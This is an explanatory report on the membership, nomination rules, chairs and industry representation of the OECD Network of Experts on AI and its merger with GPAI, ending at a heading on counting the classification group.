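# Who sat in the OECD Network of Experts on AI and who led its working groups

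## What the network is and who has sat in it

The OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) is an unpaid network that has advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on artificial intelligence since 2020. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris whose members are mostly high-income democracies. It had 38 members in December 2023, according to an OECD ministerial report (2024). In May 2019 it adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments.

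ONE AI's original task was to help governments put those Principles into practice. Its experts work in thematic groups, which the OECD at first called working groups and since 2022 has mostly called expert groups. In its terms of reference for participants, the OECD (2024) expects each group to meet online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and to exchange documents in between. OECD staff (the Secretariat) run the groups and draft the reports. In July 2024 the OECD partnered with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fifteen founding members launched in 2020, and ONE AI's experts became part of a larger GPAI community.

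### Where the network stands inside the OECD

The OECD Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission sit, takes the organisation's official decisions. Below it is the Digital Policy Committee, where government delegates examine digital policy. A Council resolution first established the committee in 1982. The committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy until 2024, agreed in July 2019 to create ONE AI as an informal network. According to the OECD's terms of reference, it had renewed the network's mandate every year up to 2024.

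The committee also has a Working Party on AI Governance, an official body since 2022, which directs its programme on AI. Member governments appoint the Working Party's delegates, who are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy. The OECD calls ONE AI, by contrast, an "informal advisory group". Its experts cannot take official decisions, issue guidance in the OECD's name or claim to represent the organisation.

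For example, the Expert Group on AI Futures, the part of ONE AI that studies how the technology may develop, had a draft report ready in June 2024. Members sent in comments, the Secretariat incorporated them, and the text then went to the Working Party for review before publication, as the OECD (2024) explained in its summary of that month's meeting. Members of ONE AI therefore see a text early and can shape it, though governments see it afterwards and can still change it.

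Outside government, the OECD recognises four stakeholder bodies in this field. All four take part in the Working Party and nominate people to the network:

- Business at OECD (BIAC) speaks for companies and employers.
- The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) speaks for organised labour.
- The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) brings in civil society groups, for instance on privacy.
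- The Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) brings in the internet's technical community, including standards organisations.

The Secretariat or a group's co-chairs also invite experts without a nomination. Much of the argument over who is represented is about these invitations.

### Two bodies called AIGO

The OECD has used the abbreviation AIGO for two different bodies, so it is easy to credit a person with a seat on the wrong one. The OECD set up its first expert group on AI in May 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and called it AIGO. That group scoped the AI Principles, worked out a shared understanding of what an AI system is, and described the stages of such a system's life. The OECD published both the understanding and the description as the group's deliberations. In early 2022 the committee promoted ONE AI's group on national AI policies to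 an official body, the Working Party, and the OECD reused the abbreviation for it.

The first expert group's full members included company staff, trade unionists and academics as well as officials, whereas the Working Party's members are governments. "Member of AIGO" on a CV is therefore ambiguous without a date. It means the first expert group in 2018 or 2019, and the Working Party from 2022.

The OECD's English web page lists the 2018–19 members under the name AIGO, but the French version, *Liste des participants au groupe d'experts de l'OCDE sur l'IA (ONE AI)*, lists the same names under ONE AI, a network that did not yet exist. This is probably a labelling error, because the French page still describes the Korean vice-minister Wonki Min as "AIGO Chair". Anyone who relies on the French page will count people as ONE AI members who may never have joined it.

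### Who sat in the first expert group

On the 2018–19 roster, the OECD recorded the channel through which each member joined. The roster lists 55 members, which is consistent with the "more than 50" in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). The table below recounts them by channel, and its last column counts people who worked for companies.

| Channel | Members | From companies |
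|---|---|---|
| National delegations (23 countries) | 31 | 0 |
| European Commission | 2 | 0 |
| BIAC (business) | 4 | 4 |
| CSISAC (civil society) | 2 | 0 |
| ITAC (technical community) | 1 | 0 |
| TUAC (trade unions) | 2 | 0 |
| Invited experts | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 9 |

Governments and the Commission filled 60% of the seats, but not all their delegates were civil servants. At least six of the national delegates worked at universities or research institutes, including two professors from Japan and Slovenia's Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute. Going by the titles on the roster, 15 of the 55 members (27%) were women.

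Barry O'Brien of IBM, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, Ludovic Peran and Norberto Andrade held the four business seats. The roster does not list an employer for Peran or Andrade, though Andrade was at Facebook by February 2020. Counting only those four seats, business had 7% of the group.

Counting the invited experts more than doubles that figure. Five of the thirteen came from companies: Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI; Verity Harding, co-lead of DeepMind's ethics and society team; Jason Stanley of Element AI; Dudu Mimran of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Israel; and Michel Morvan, who was affiliated with both the research institute IRT SystemX and the software company Cosmo Tech. They brought the company total to nine of 55 seats, or 16%, though Morvan is a borderline case and the total would be eight without him. Either way, about half of the industry members, including both from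 frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models), were there at the OECD's invitation rather than as nominees of organised business.

The invited experts also included people from outside industry. Five of the others were academics or public researchers, from Harvard, MIT and the French institute INRIA. Two ran civil society organisations, and one was a UNESCO official. Civil society had as many people in the group by invitation as through CSISAC, while the unions had only TUAC's two nominees.

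The OECD also thanked nine contributors and eight people who had helped the subgroups, among them Michael Witbrock of IBM Research. These seventeen people contributed without being members, though biographies can easily make this unclear.

### The first meeting of ONE AI

ONE AI first met on 26 and 27 February 2020 at the OECD's headquarters, and Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired the meeting. The OECD (2020) reported that the network by then had representatives from 30 countries, the European Commission and all four stakeholder bodies. It also had people from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and the Secretariat had invited additional experts to fill gaps.

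The experts discussed how to classify AI systems and how to turn the Principles into guidance, and compared the codes, standards and laws that others were already trying. At a lunch with members of parliament, the speakers for the network were Eric Badique of the European Commission, Clara Neppel of IEEE (an engineers' association that writes technical standards), Barry O'Brien of IBM and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international union federation. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil society group, presented a set of guidelines for AI, and Andrade described Facebook's initiatives in the same session. Jack Clark explained how OpenAI had handled its language model GPT-2, and Douglas Eck presented a Google research programme.

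There was a good deal of continuity with the first expert group, as at least thirteen of its 55 members were on the programme in Paris, including Clark, O'Brien, Colclough, Rotenberg and Grobelnik. But the programme is not a reliable membership list. The OECD individually identified only the four lunch speakers and the chair as members of ONE AI, and others on the agenda may have come as guests. Eck's appearance, for example, does not establish that Google had a seat.

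### How large the network has been

The published figures for the size of ONE AI don't form a consistent series because they count different things. The lowest is 88 members, from *Catelijne Muller becomes member of OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE.AI)*, an undated notice by the Dutch organisation ALLAI announcing its president's appointment. That figure covered nominees of member states and international organisations plus a "limited number" of invited experts. Muller was joining the group on national AI policies, which ran from February 2020 to March 2022, so the notice dates from that period, most likely near its start.

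By mid-2021, the OECD's slides for a public consultation on classifying AI systems gave a total of "200+ AI experts" across three working groups and a task force on computing power. The network had therefore probably more than doubled in about a year.

A public directory of the OECD's wider AI community has shown 597 entries, but it includes partners who advise the OECD without belonging to the network. A survey on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which an AI system should face extra measures, is a better indication of how many people were active. It drew 166 participants from ONE AI, according to the OECD's (2025) summary of a November 2024 meeting. That is a minimum, since some members will have ignored the questionnaire.

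The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* gives the 2026 figure as "over 500 AI specialists". This is the whole expert community of the merged GPAI, which also includes expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. Some of the increase since 2021 must come from the merger, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published numbers.

### The AI Futures group and the frontier labs

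After 2020, frontier-lab staff are easiest to find in the Expert Group on AI Futures, which first met on 13 July 2023. The OECD described it as 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women, drawn from government, the private sector, academia and civil society. Its co-chairs wrote on the OECD's blog that they had spent several months building the membership with OECD staff and had looked for variety in gender, geography, subject, technical or policy background, and "positions on current debates in the AI community".

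The participant list for that first meeting also has 54 names, though five are OECD staff or advisers. Three of the other 49 worked for frontier labs: Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI, Nicklas Lundblad ran global policy and public affairs at DeepMind, and Laurens van der Maaten was a senior research director at Meta AI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is a fourth if Microsoft counts as a frontier lab. Intel, Sony and IBM had one person each. In total, seven of the 49, or 14%, came from large technology companies. Adding the head of a small market research firm and the founder of a technology newsletter would raise the share to 18%.

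Industry's share was thus close to its 2018–19 level. Government's share was far lower. Six of the 49 worked for a national government or the European Commission, compared with 33 of 55 in the first expert group. Universities, think tanks and non-profits made up most of the difference. Several of these, such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, work on extreme risks from AI. Others, such as Access Now and the AI Now Institute, are better known for work on rights and on the power of technology companies. The list included neither Anthropic nor any trade union.

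Unlike the earlier roster, this list does not record how each person came to join, so it is impossible to tell whether BIAC nominated Leung and Lundblad or the OECD approached them directly, as it had Clark and Harding.

Being on the list also did not guarantee regular attendance. For the second meeting, in September 2023, the OECD (2024) published 37 names, 33 of which had been on the July list. OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were all absent, while Intel and IBM attended again. A tally of company seats could therefore overstate how much the four absent companies took part, although one missed meeting is weak evidence and their employees may well have contributed in writing. Such tallies can also count the same person under research in one year and industry in another. Nozha Boujemaa, one of the new names, had been an invited expert in 2018–19 as a researcher at INRIA, but by 2023 she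 worked for the sports retailer Decathlon.

The group kept growing, to more than 65 members by June 2024 and to 70 by that November, according to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*. Some members said it was hard for everyone to contribute properly in a meeting of 65 people and asked for smaller sub-groups, which the co-chairs were setting up by March 2025. Government delegates and experts from elsewhere in the network could attend the June and November 2024 meetings, so attendance no longer indicated membership.

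At the March 2025 meeting, Ashley Zlatinov, Anthropic's head of product public policy, demonstrated how the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help congressional staff with research and drafting. The OECD (2025) named her as a presenter but did not call her a member, so the demonstration is not evidence of membership. Outsiders also cannot trace what the labs' employees argued in the ordinary discussions, because the group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to attribute it. The published summaries mostly credit opinions to "one expert" or "some members".

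## How an expert gets a seat and keeps it

An expert joins ONE AI by joining one of its groups, either when a government or stakeholder body nominates them or when the OECD invites them. The OECD published the rules for both routes in its terms of reference of 17 July 2024, which contain no procedure for experts to apply on their own behalf.

### Nomination by a government or stakeholder body

Under the OECD's terms, a delegate who represents a government or one of the four stakeholder bodies at the OECD nominates a candidate by emailing the Secretariat. The email sets out the candidate's qualifications and experience and says which group the candidate would join. The Secretariat passes this on to the group's co-chairs, who decide whether to invite the candidate.

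The only stated requirements for candidates are that they know AI policy and related issues and can use the groups' online tools. The co-chairs have no deadline for answering and don't have to give reasons. If they turned down good candidates, the delegations concerned would know but outsiders probably would not. A delegation can also fail to look for candidates beyond its own ministry. This is easier to spot, because a country with plenty of AI researchers would have only officials on the member list.

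Each OECD member country may nominate up to two experts per group as members. Partner countries, which take part in the committee's work without belonging to the OECD, may do the same only if the co-chairs and Secretariat invite them to. Each stakeholder body also has two places per group, and any additional nominees become observers. Countries can sometimes add observers too.

These limits are weak because observers do almost everything members do. They join the same discussions and have the same duty to contribute. The OECD sees "no substantive difference" between the two, except that members may get priority when an in-person meeting is short of space. The groups mostly meet online, so BIAC would lose very little by having two members and five observers in a group instead of seven members.

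The limits would also allow a single group to have 84 members, before any observers or invited experts, if all 38 OECD countries and the four stakeholder bodies filled their places. By comparison, the AI Futures group had 70 people in November 2024. A check of a group's balance needs to include observers as well as members, because a list of members alone could look balanced when the discussion was not.

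When the Secretariat runs a group jointly with another OECD body, that body's delegates can also nominate experts. The OECD asks each country's two sets of delegates to coordinate their choices. Otherwise, the group could end up with two people from one country who duplicate each other.

### Invitation by the Secretariat or the co-chairs

The Secretariat and the co-chairs can also invite experts whom nobody has nominated, either to add specialised expertise or to correct an imbalance between disciplines, sectors, genders or regions. The terms also mention "other relevant concerns", which could cover almost anything. There is no limit on the number of invited experts. It is unclear who makes the final decision, because one paragraph requires the Secretariat to get the co-chairs' approval, while another requires it only to consult them.

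Invitation is useful because delegations choose their experts separately and none is responsible for the group as a whole. If twenty governments each send a lawyer, only the Secretariat and the co-chairs can notice that the group has no engineers. When the co-chairs of the AI Futures group announced the membership they had assembled with OECD staff, they also promised to address any gaps.

The risk is that people tend to invite people they already know. Signs of this would be several members coming from the same few institutions, or the group growing without adding the kinds of people it lacks.

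How an expert gets and keeps a seat depends heavily on the channel. For example, if a policy director at a software company wants to join the group on AI incidents through BIAC, she must first persuade it to nominate her. She then takes one of BIAC's two member places or joins as an observer. At the end of the year, BIAC can recommend that she stay or propose someone else.

She also belongs to an organised delegation with access to ministers. Ulrik Knudsen of Netcompany, who co-chairs BIAC's digital policy committee, represented BIAC at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, where it also took part in GPAI's ministerial council, according to Business at OECD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

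If the Secretariat instead invites the same director for her knowledge of incident reporting, she doesn't take up a BIAC place, even though she has the same employer and may well make the same arguments. BIAC has no say in whether she stays, and she has no duty to represent business as a whole. The Secretariat could invite four more people from software companies without any of them counting toward the business limit.

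Outsiders could tell which route an expert had taken to her seat from a list like the OECD's 2018–19 roster, but not from one like the AI Futures list.

### What keeps a seat

A seat lasts one year and can be renewed any number of times. Around the end of the year, the OECD asks experts whether they want to continue and asks delegations whether they want to keep or replace their nominees. The co-chairs, in agreement with the Secretariat, then decide whether to renew each expert, considering their interest, attendance and participation, and whether the group still needs their expertise.

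The Secretariat records who attends each meeting and may report a nominee's attendance to the delegation that nominated them. If the co-chairs didn't enforce the attendance rule, people would stay on the member list long after they stopped coming. Readers could check for this by comparing that list with the names of those who attended individual meetings, where the OECD publishes both.

A seat is usually tied to the expert's job. An expert who changes jobs has to tell the Secretariat and the nominating body, which then decide whether to keep the expert or nominate a replacement. This matters most when the expert changes sectors. If a university researcher joins an AI company and nobody acts on it, the group has one more industry member and one fewer academic, although the names on the list are the same. Out-of-date employers on the list would be a sign of this. Invited experts have no nominating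 body, and the terms do not specify who besides the Secretariat should assess their job changes.

The OECD doesn't pay participants or co-chairs or cover their travel to meetings, though participants can ask for reimbursement in exceptional circumstances. It puts the minimum commitment at about 2.5 hours a month, or 30 hours a year, based on a 90-minute meeting and an hour of preparatory calls with the co-chairs. The groups meet only every six to eight weeks, so the meetings themselves average about an hour a month. But the figure leaves out some of the work between meetings. The OECD told members of the AI Futures group that it might also ask them to review draft reports and fill in questionnaires, and promised to keep this burden small.

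A company's policy team or a ministry can fit thirty hours into somebody's job, but a freelance researcher or a small charity gives that time unpaid. A trip to Paris adds the cost of a hotel and perhaps a long flight. Unpaid seats therefore probably favour people whose employers cover their time. If so, small organisations on the member list would tend to attend less often, comment on fewer drafts and drop out sooner at renewal.

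People also stay away for reasons other than money. The four technology companies missing from the second AI Futures meeting could all easily have paid for the staff time.

### Confidentiality and conflicts of interest

Participants may not share a group's material without permission from its source, and they should not use the group's discussions or documents for any other purpose. Read strictly, this prevents BIAC's nominee from sending a draft to their own employer, or to BIAC's member companies for comment. The Secretariat records the meetings for its own use only.

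BIAC can still see much of this material by another route. Stakeholder representatives at the OECD have access to most documents and can discuss them directly with governments, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). The confidentiality rule therefore mainly affects when an organisation sees a text and who may share it. A breach would be hard to prove, and the most likely sign would be a company paper that responded to a draft before the OECD had released it.

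The OECD expects participants to be impartial and to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If a conflict arises, they must tell the Secretariat and the co-chairs immediately. They can then withdraw from the discussion or appoint a temporary stand-in. The Secretariat and co-chairs handle each case individually.

The terms do not require experts to declare their interests, publicly or privately, when they join. The closest thing to public disclosure is the short biography that the OECD may put online, which need not mention shares, consulting work or research funding. The terms also do not define "conflict of interest", which is awkward in groups that recruit people partly because of where they work. An employee of a frontier lab has a stake in almost any discussion of risk thresholds, but may also know the most about how the lab would apply them.

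A stand-in may not solve the problem either. If the policy director in the example above sent a colleague from the same company instead, the company's interest would still be represented. The OECD also expects experts to exercise judgement regardless of the interests of whoever appointed them, but nominees have a reason not to be too independent if the body that nominated them can recommend a replacement every year.

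Outsiders are unlikely to notice if any of this goes wrong, because the terms do not require the Secretariat to publish withdrawals and the summaries rarely identify speakers. A nominating body that wants more assurance could ask its candidate for a written declaration before sending the email.

### What the merger with GPAI changed

In July 2024, the OECD (2024) announced that it would pool its expert groups with those of GPAI. GPAI had recruited its experts differently. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), people could nominate themselves and sat as individuals, not as representatives of a country or organisation. They also had to declare on joining that they had no conflict of interest. The number of experts could not exceed six times the number of GPAI members, which would have meant a limit of 174 for the 29 members that Brookings counted in 2024.

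In its concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) proposed a single expert community, to which all members of the new partnership could nominate people. The Secretariat could still invite others for balance. Members could also designate national AI institutes to take part alongside individual experts. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | GPAI, 2022 | ONE AI, July 2024 | Merger plan, June 2024 |
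|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose an expert | GPAI members, or the expert | Governments and stakeholder bodies | All members of the merged GPAI |
| Places per country | Three | Two per group, plus observers | No figure |
| Who decides | GPAI's Executive Council | The group's co-chairs | Not specified |
| Length of a seat | Three years, renewable | One year, renewable | No time limit planned |
| Conflicts of interest | Declaration on joining, then recusal | Report when one arises, then recusal or a stand-in | No rule |

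The concept note's plan for no time limits seems inconsistent with the one-year seats in the terms of reference, which the OECD published only three weeks later. The two are probably compatible if "no time limits" means that an expert may serve for any number of years, subject to annual review. But neither document contains that explanation, and someone reading only the concept note could easily think that a seat was permanent.

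Neither 2024 document provides for self-nomination, which closed a route for people without contacts in a ministry or stakeholder body. GPAI planned to contact all existing experts about the merger, but those who had originally nominated themselves had no delegation to recommend their renewal. Unless the Secretariat recommended them instead, they could drop out without anyone deciding that they should.

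The merger also let more countries nominate experts. It added six non-OECD countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), and the OECD reported that Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. That makes 46 countries plus the European Union. A country that wants to join must now show that it can nominate experts with sufficient knowledge of AI, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

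The change may also have affected what experts could expect from the work. Many GPAI experts had believed they would help make policy recommendations, while several governments wanted them to produce only practical tools. Brookings describes the frustration that followed and argues that experts are busy and need to know what role and impact they will have. Nominating bodies could reduce the risk of similar frustration by telling candidates at the outset that the groups advise governments, which make the decisions.

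### The rules in force in 2026

The July 2024 terms appear to be still in force. The OECD was offering them for download in March 2026, and its page on the expert community still referred readers to them in July. On that page, the OECD also repeats that delegations renew or replace their representatives every year. The site menu on an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, still links to the page. GPAI (2026) did not mention new rules for experts in its summary of the February ministerial meeting. This evidence is indirect, since the OECD could have changed its practice and left the old document online.

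The terms and the concept note conflict in a way that could affect a nomination today. Under the terms, OECD members may nominate two experts per group, but partner countries need an invitation to do so. The concept note puts all GPAI members on an equal footing in every aspect of the partnership's work. It is therefore unclear whether Senegal, for example, has two places per group by right or only when the co-chairs and Secretariat offer them. A delegation in that position should ask the Secretariat before it promises anyone a seat.

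People without a nomination can still contribute to projects at the expert centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* invites messages from anyone who wants to offer expertise. Someone can help with a project without having a seat in an expert group, so a CV that mentions "GPAI expert" work should also name the group or project and the dates.

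## Who chaired the working groups and what chairs decide

The Secretariat appoints the co-chairs who admit experts and renew their membership. The co-chairs also influence what a group discusses and when it is considered to have reached agreement.

### How the OECD chooses co-chairs

Under the OECD's terms of reference, two or more co-chairs lead each group. The Secretariat nominates and selects them after consulting member countries and, where appropriate, other experts. The terms give a group's members no vote. The only requirement for an individual candidate is a profile that suits the group's objectives.

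The OECD also commits to seeking variety among the co-chairs in nationality, gender and stakeholder group, including a balance between government, the private sector and civil society. It sets no quota, and a group with only two co-chairs cannot include all three sectors. Several chairs have been academics, but the rule does not mention universities, so a professor could count towards civil society or none of the three sectors.

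A co-chair commits three to five hours a month, compared with a minimum of about 2.5 for other participants. The terms set no limit on how long someone may chair. They also have no procedure for replacing a chair who does the job badly, so the Secretariat presumably decides whether to replace one.

### What co-chairs decide

Besides deciding on membership, the co-chairs help the Secretariat set a group's direction, moderate its sessions and track its progress. There is no minimum attendance for meetings, so the co-chairs judge whether enough people are present to go ahead. They also present the group's work to the Working Party and the Digital Policy Committee. In the AI Futures group, the co-chairs and OECD staff propose the topics for each meeting, so a chair can influence what the group considers before anyone drafts a report.

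The co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means that nobody speaks against a report or recommendation in the group's last meetings or through its official channels, so silence counts as agreement. If some people object, the group can settle for "rough" consensus, in which a "broad majority" agrees. The OECD defines a broad majority as at least 50% plus one, so in a group of 70, such as AI Futures, 36 people could prevail over 34.

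It is also unclear whether the 50% refers to everyone in the group or only to those who take part in the discussion. If only participants count, 21 people at a meeting of 40 would be enough, even in a group of 70. The terms don't describe a formal vote, so the co-chairs probably have to judge the level of support from the discussion and any written comments.

A group's failure to reach even rough consensus does not necessarily stop a report. The Secretariat may still draw on the discussion if it describes the disagreement neutrally. After a comment period closes, the group reopens an issue only if there is consensus that new information justifies it, so experts should put any objections to a draft in writing before the deadline.

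### Who writes and approves the reports

The Secretariat's drafts should accurately reflect the group's discussions and choices. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written by two OECD staff members, gives an unusually full account of how this works. The Secretariat presented a concept note with a working definition of an AI incident to the Working Party in November 2022, two months before the OECD formally set up the expert group on incidents. That group's co-chairs therefore already had a definition to work from when they started.

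The expert group discussed the text at six meetings between March 2023 and February 2024, and the Working Party discussed it at five of its own. The Digital Policy Committee then approved it by written procedure in March 2024. The co-chairs had many chances to change the wording, but they needed to persuade both the staff who held the draft and the governments that had to approve it.

*State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), the first report on how countries were carrying out the Principles, followed a similar process. OECD staff again wrote the report, and the co-chairs led a group that discussed 24 case studies in 90-minute online meetings. One co-chair, András Hlács, was also vice-chair of the committee that approved the report in April 2021, so he could influence the text both as an expert and as an official, though he could not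 approve it alone.

### The leadership record

Adam Murray of the US State Department, who led the first meeting, chaired ONE AI as a whole and was also a US delegate to the committee above it, according to the OECD. The 2024 terms provide chairs for the individual groups but not for the whole network, so Murray's position seems to have no current equivalent.

The network planned three subgroups at that first meeting, on classifying AI systems, putting trustworthy AI into practice, and national policies. It added a task force on computing power in late 2020. Slides by the OECD (2022) show a different set of four groups by December of that year, covering risk and accountability, incidents, compute and climate, and foresight. The table lists the known co-chairs of all these groups and their employers at the time.

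| Group | Co-chairs | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of AI systems | Marko Grobelnik (Jožef Stefan Institute); Dewey Murdick (Georgetown University); Jack Clark (several affiliations); Sebastian Hallensleben (VDE, a German technical association) | From 2020; Clark in 2020–21 |
| Trustworthy AI, also called tools and accountability | Nozha Boujemaa (IKEA); Andrea Renda (Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank); Barry O'Brien (IBM) | Ended in early 2023 |
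| National AI policies | András Hlács (Hungary's delegation to the OECD); Michael Sellitto (Stanford University) | Both in post by June 2021 |
| Compute, later compute and climate | Keith Strier (NVIDIA); Jennifer Tyldesley (UK government); Jack Clark (Anthropic); earlier, Sana Khareghani (UK government) and Satoshi Matsuoka (RIKEN, a Japanese research institute) | From late 2020 |
| Risk and accountability | Nozha Boujemaa (IKEA); Sebastian Hallensleben (VDE); Andrea Renda (Centre for European Policy Studies) | Group in place by December 2022 |
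| Incidents | Irina Orssich (European Commission); Elham Tabassi (NIST, the US standards agency); Marko Grobelnik (Jožef Stefan Institute); Mark Latonero (White House) | From January 2023 |
| AI Futures (foresight) | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley); Francesca Rossi (IBM); Michael Schönstein (German government) | From July 2023 |

These 24 positions went to 19 people, because five chaired two groups each. Boujemaa and Renda, for example, led the trustworthy AI group, which finished in early 2023 according to the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*. They also led the group on risk and accountability, where the OECD lists Hallensleben alongside them instead of O'Brien. Reappointing chairs gives the Secretariat people who know the process but leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

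Seven of the 19 worked for governments or the European Commission and five for companies. The other seven came from universities, research institutes, a think tank and a technical association. None came from a trade union or an organisation that campaigns on consumer or digital rights. Matsuoka appears to have been the only one based outside Europe and North America.

All of these people were chosen before the OECD published the July 2024 terms, so the list cannot show whether the Secretariat has followed the rule on balance since then. Before then, some groups were far from meeting that standard. The incidents group's co-chairs were three public officials and a researcher, with nobody from business or a civil society organisation.

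#### Did NVIDIA and Anthropic co-chair the compute group?

Strier and Clark co-chaired the compute group. The OECD's page for the group lists them as co-chairs with Tyldesley, and lists Khareghani and Matsuoka as former co-chairs. *Jack Clark*, a biography from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, also describes Clark as co-chair. *Keith Strier*, an OECD speaker page for the COP27 climate summit, gives Strier the same role while he was a vice president at NVIDIA.

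Strier had a potential conflict of interest. He led the AI Nations Initiative at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run much of the world's AI, and the initiative helped governments acquire AI infrastructure. The group he co-chaired was working out how governments could measure their computing capacity, partly to inform national investment. A measure that made countries look short of computing power could have helped NVIDIA's sales.

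The OECD also had good reason to want hardware makers and cloud companies in the group, because they knew the market and held much of the relevant data. Strier shared the chair with a British official, and there is no evidence that he steered the work towards NVIDIA's interests. But a body choosing a chair in a similar position should ask, before the group starts work, how it will handle the conflict of interest.

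#### Who chairs the groups in 2026

The current chairs are hard to identify. The OECD's *AI Compute*, the compute group's page as of November 2026, describes the group's task but doesn't name a chair. Strier has moved to AMD, another chip company, according to *Keith Strier*, his profile in the OECD's expert directory. The profile still lists him as co-chair of "Compute and Climate", an old name for the group, so this part may be out of date.

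Rossi and Russell were still chairing the AI Futures group in November 2024, according to *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* by Emerj, a market research firm whose head attended the meeting. This does not show that they still chair it two years later. Hlács has since joined the Secretariat, whose staff select the chairs, as a policy analyst, according to the OECD's *Andras Hlacs*.

GPAI's mid-2024 list of ONE AI groups also includes one on data and privacy and one on an AI index, but it names no chairs. It is unclear who has led those two groups or the OECD's work with experts on AI in health. A biography that calls someone a co-chair may be years old, so the Secretariat is a safer source for current names.

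### The classification group and Jack Clark

The classification group produced a framework, which the OECD (2022) published in February 2022. It is meant to help governments describe an AI system before deciding what policy the system needs. The framework has five dimensions: the people and environment a system affects, its economic context, its data and input, the AI model, and the system's task and output. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a video recommendation system might use similar models but differ greatly in whom they affect and how much harm a mistake could do.

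The co-chairs contributed more to writing this report than the chairs of the incidents or national policies groups did to theirs. Karine Perset of the OECD led the drafting, and ten other people researched and drafted key sections. Three were OECD staff, and three were the co-chairs Clark, Grobelnik and Murdick. The other four were Hallensleben, Catherine Aiken of Georgetown University, Tim Rudner of the University of Oxford and Peter Cihon of the software company GitHub.

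The drafters worked under several checks. More than 60 experts took part in the group, and the OECD held a public consultation in June 2021. It received over 800 survey responses, though only 151 were complete, and made significant revisions. A draft the OECD presented at a conference session in February 2021 had four dimensions, so the structure changed before publication. The committee approved the final text in January 2022.

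The report tests the framework on four AI systems, including GPT-3, a language model made by Clark's former employer, OpenAI. Its acknowledgements do not list who drafted each section, so readers cannot tell whether Clark worked on the GPT-3 example.

#### Which organisation Clark belonged to

OECD documents give Clark different affiliations, mostly because he changed jobs. He was still OpenAI's policy director at ONE AI's first meeting in February 2020. For the conference session a year later, the OECD listed him under the AI Index, an annual survey of AI progress connected with Stanford University. *Jack Clark*, a biography from the US security think tank CNAS, also lists the AI Index first and describes him as a former OpenAI employee who was then co-chairing the classification group.

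The 2022 framework's acknowledgements call Jack Clark a co-chair from Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, while an annex lists him under the AI Index at Stanford. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker page from later that year, gives both as "AI Index; Anthropic". His OECD directory profile in 2026, also titled *Jack Clark*, has Anthropic in the heading, but its biography still describes him as OpenAI's policy director.

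The annex to the framework is the best evidence for when Clark co-chaired the group, because it describes him as "Co-chair in 2020-21". It lists Hallensleben as a co-chair without dates, which suggests that he took over from Clark, although the acknowledgements mention Hallensleben only as a drafter. The 2022 speaker page still lists Clark as a co-chair, but that biography is probably out of date.

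Clark's term therefore probably began while he was at OpenAI and continued after he left. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it would be wrong to credit the whole term to that company. An accurate CV entry would give the dates and each employer, and list the AI Index as an additional role.

Checking chairs' employers as well as their labels gives a more accurate picture of the balance among them. The annex lists Clark as "Technical" and his 2026 profile lists him under "Technical community", while Strier's profile lists him under "Business". Both were executives who co-chaired the compute group and worked for companies with a commercial interest in computing power, but only Strier would count towards business by label.

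### What the merger with GPAI changed for chairs

Under the July 2024 terms, co-chairs attend official OECD meetings to present work or advise, as appropriate. GPAI's concept note for the merger went further and gave the co-chairs of all the working groups a regular place in two of the new partnership's bodies:

- In the Plenary, where member governments approve reports and the work programme, co-chairs are observers. They can speak but have no part in decisions.
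- In the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary, co-chairs sit alongside governments and stakeholder bodies. They can propose agenda items and projects, but the group itself takes no decisions.

The place in the Steering Group is probably the more valuable of the two, because its members see plans early. The Secretariat outlines a report with the relevant experts, then takes the outline to the Steering Group and the Plenary before writing the full document. A co-chair can therefore comment on the outline in their own group and again in the Steering Group, where they can also comment on other groups' projects. A company could have more influence with an employee as co-chair than with one as an ordinary expert.

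This arrangement may no longer operate in 2026. The OECD's current summary of GPAI's structure does not mention co-chairs in either body. But the summary also leaves out trade unions, which the concept note gave a place on the Steering Group, and it refers readers to that note for full details. The omission of co-chairs is therefore weak evidence that they have lost their places.

The record of the February 2026 ministerial meeting does not settle the matter either. GPAI (2026) recorded that members of the expert community attended and that the three expert centres reported on their work, but did not mention the chairs of working groups. The places probably still exist formally, but the concept note allows the partnership to adjust them as the groups change, and the Plenary chooses the Steering Group's members every year. Someone invited to chair a group should ask whether the role includes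 sitting on the Steering Group. That group was expected, according to the note, to meet about once a month, which could add to the three to five hours a month that the terms already require.

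## How to judge whether industry has too large a share

The classification group is the best place to test the claim that companies have too large a share of ONE AI, because the roster attached to the OECD's 2022 report lists an employer and a label (such as "Business" or a country) for nearly every member of the group.

### Counting the classification group

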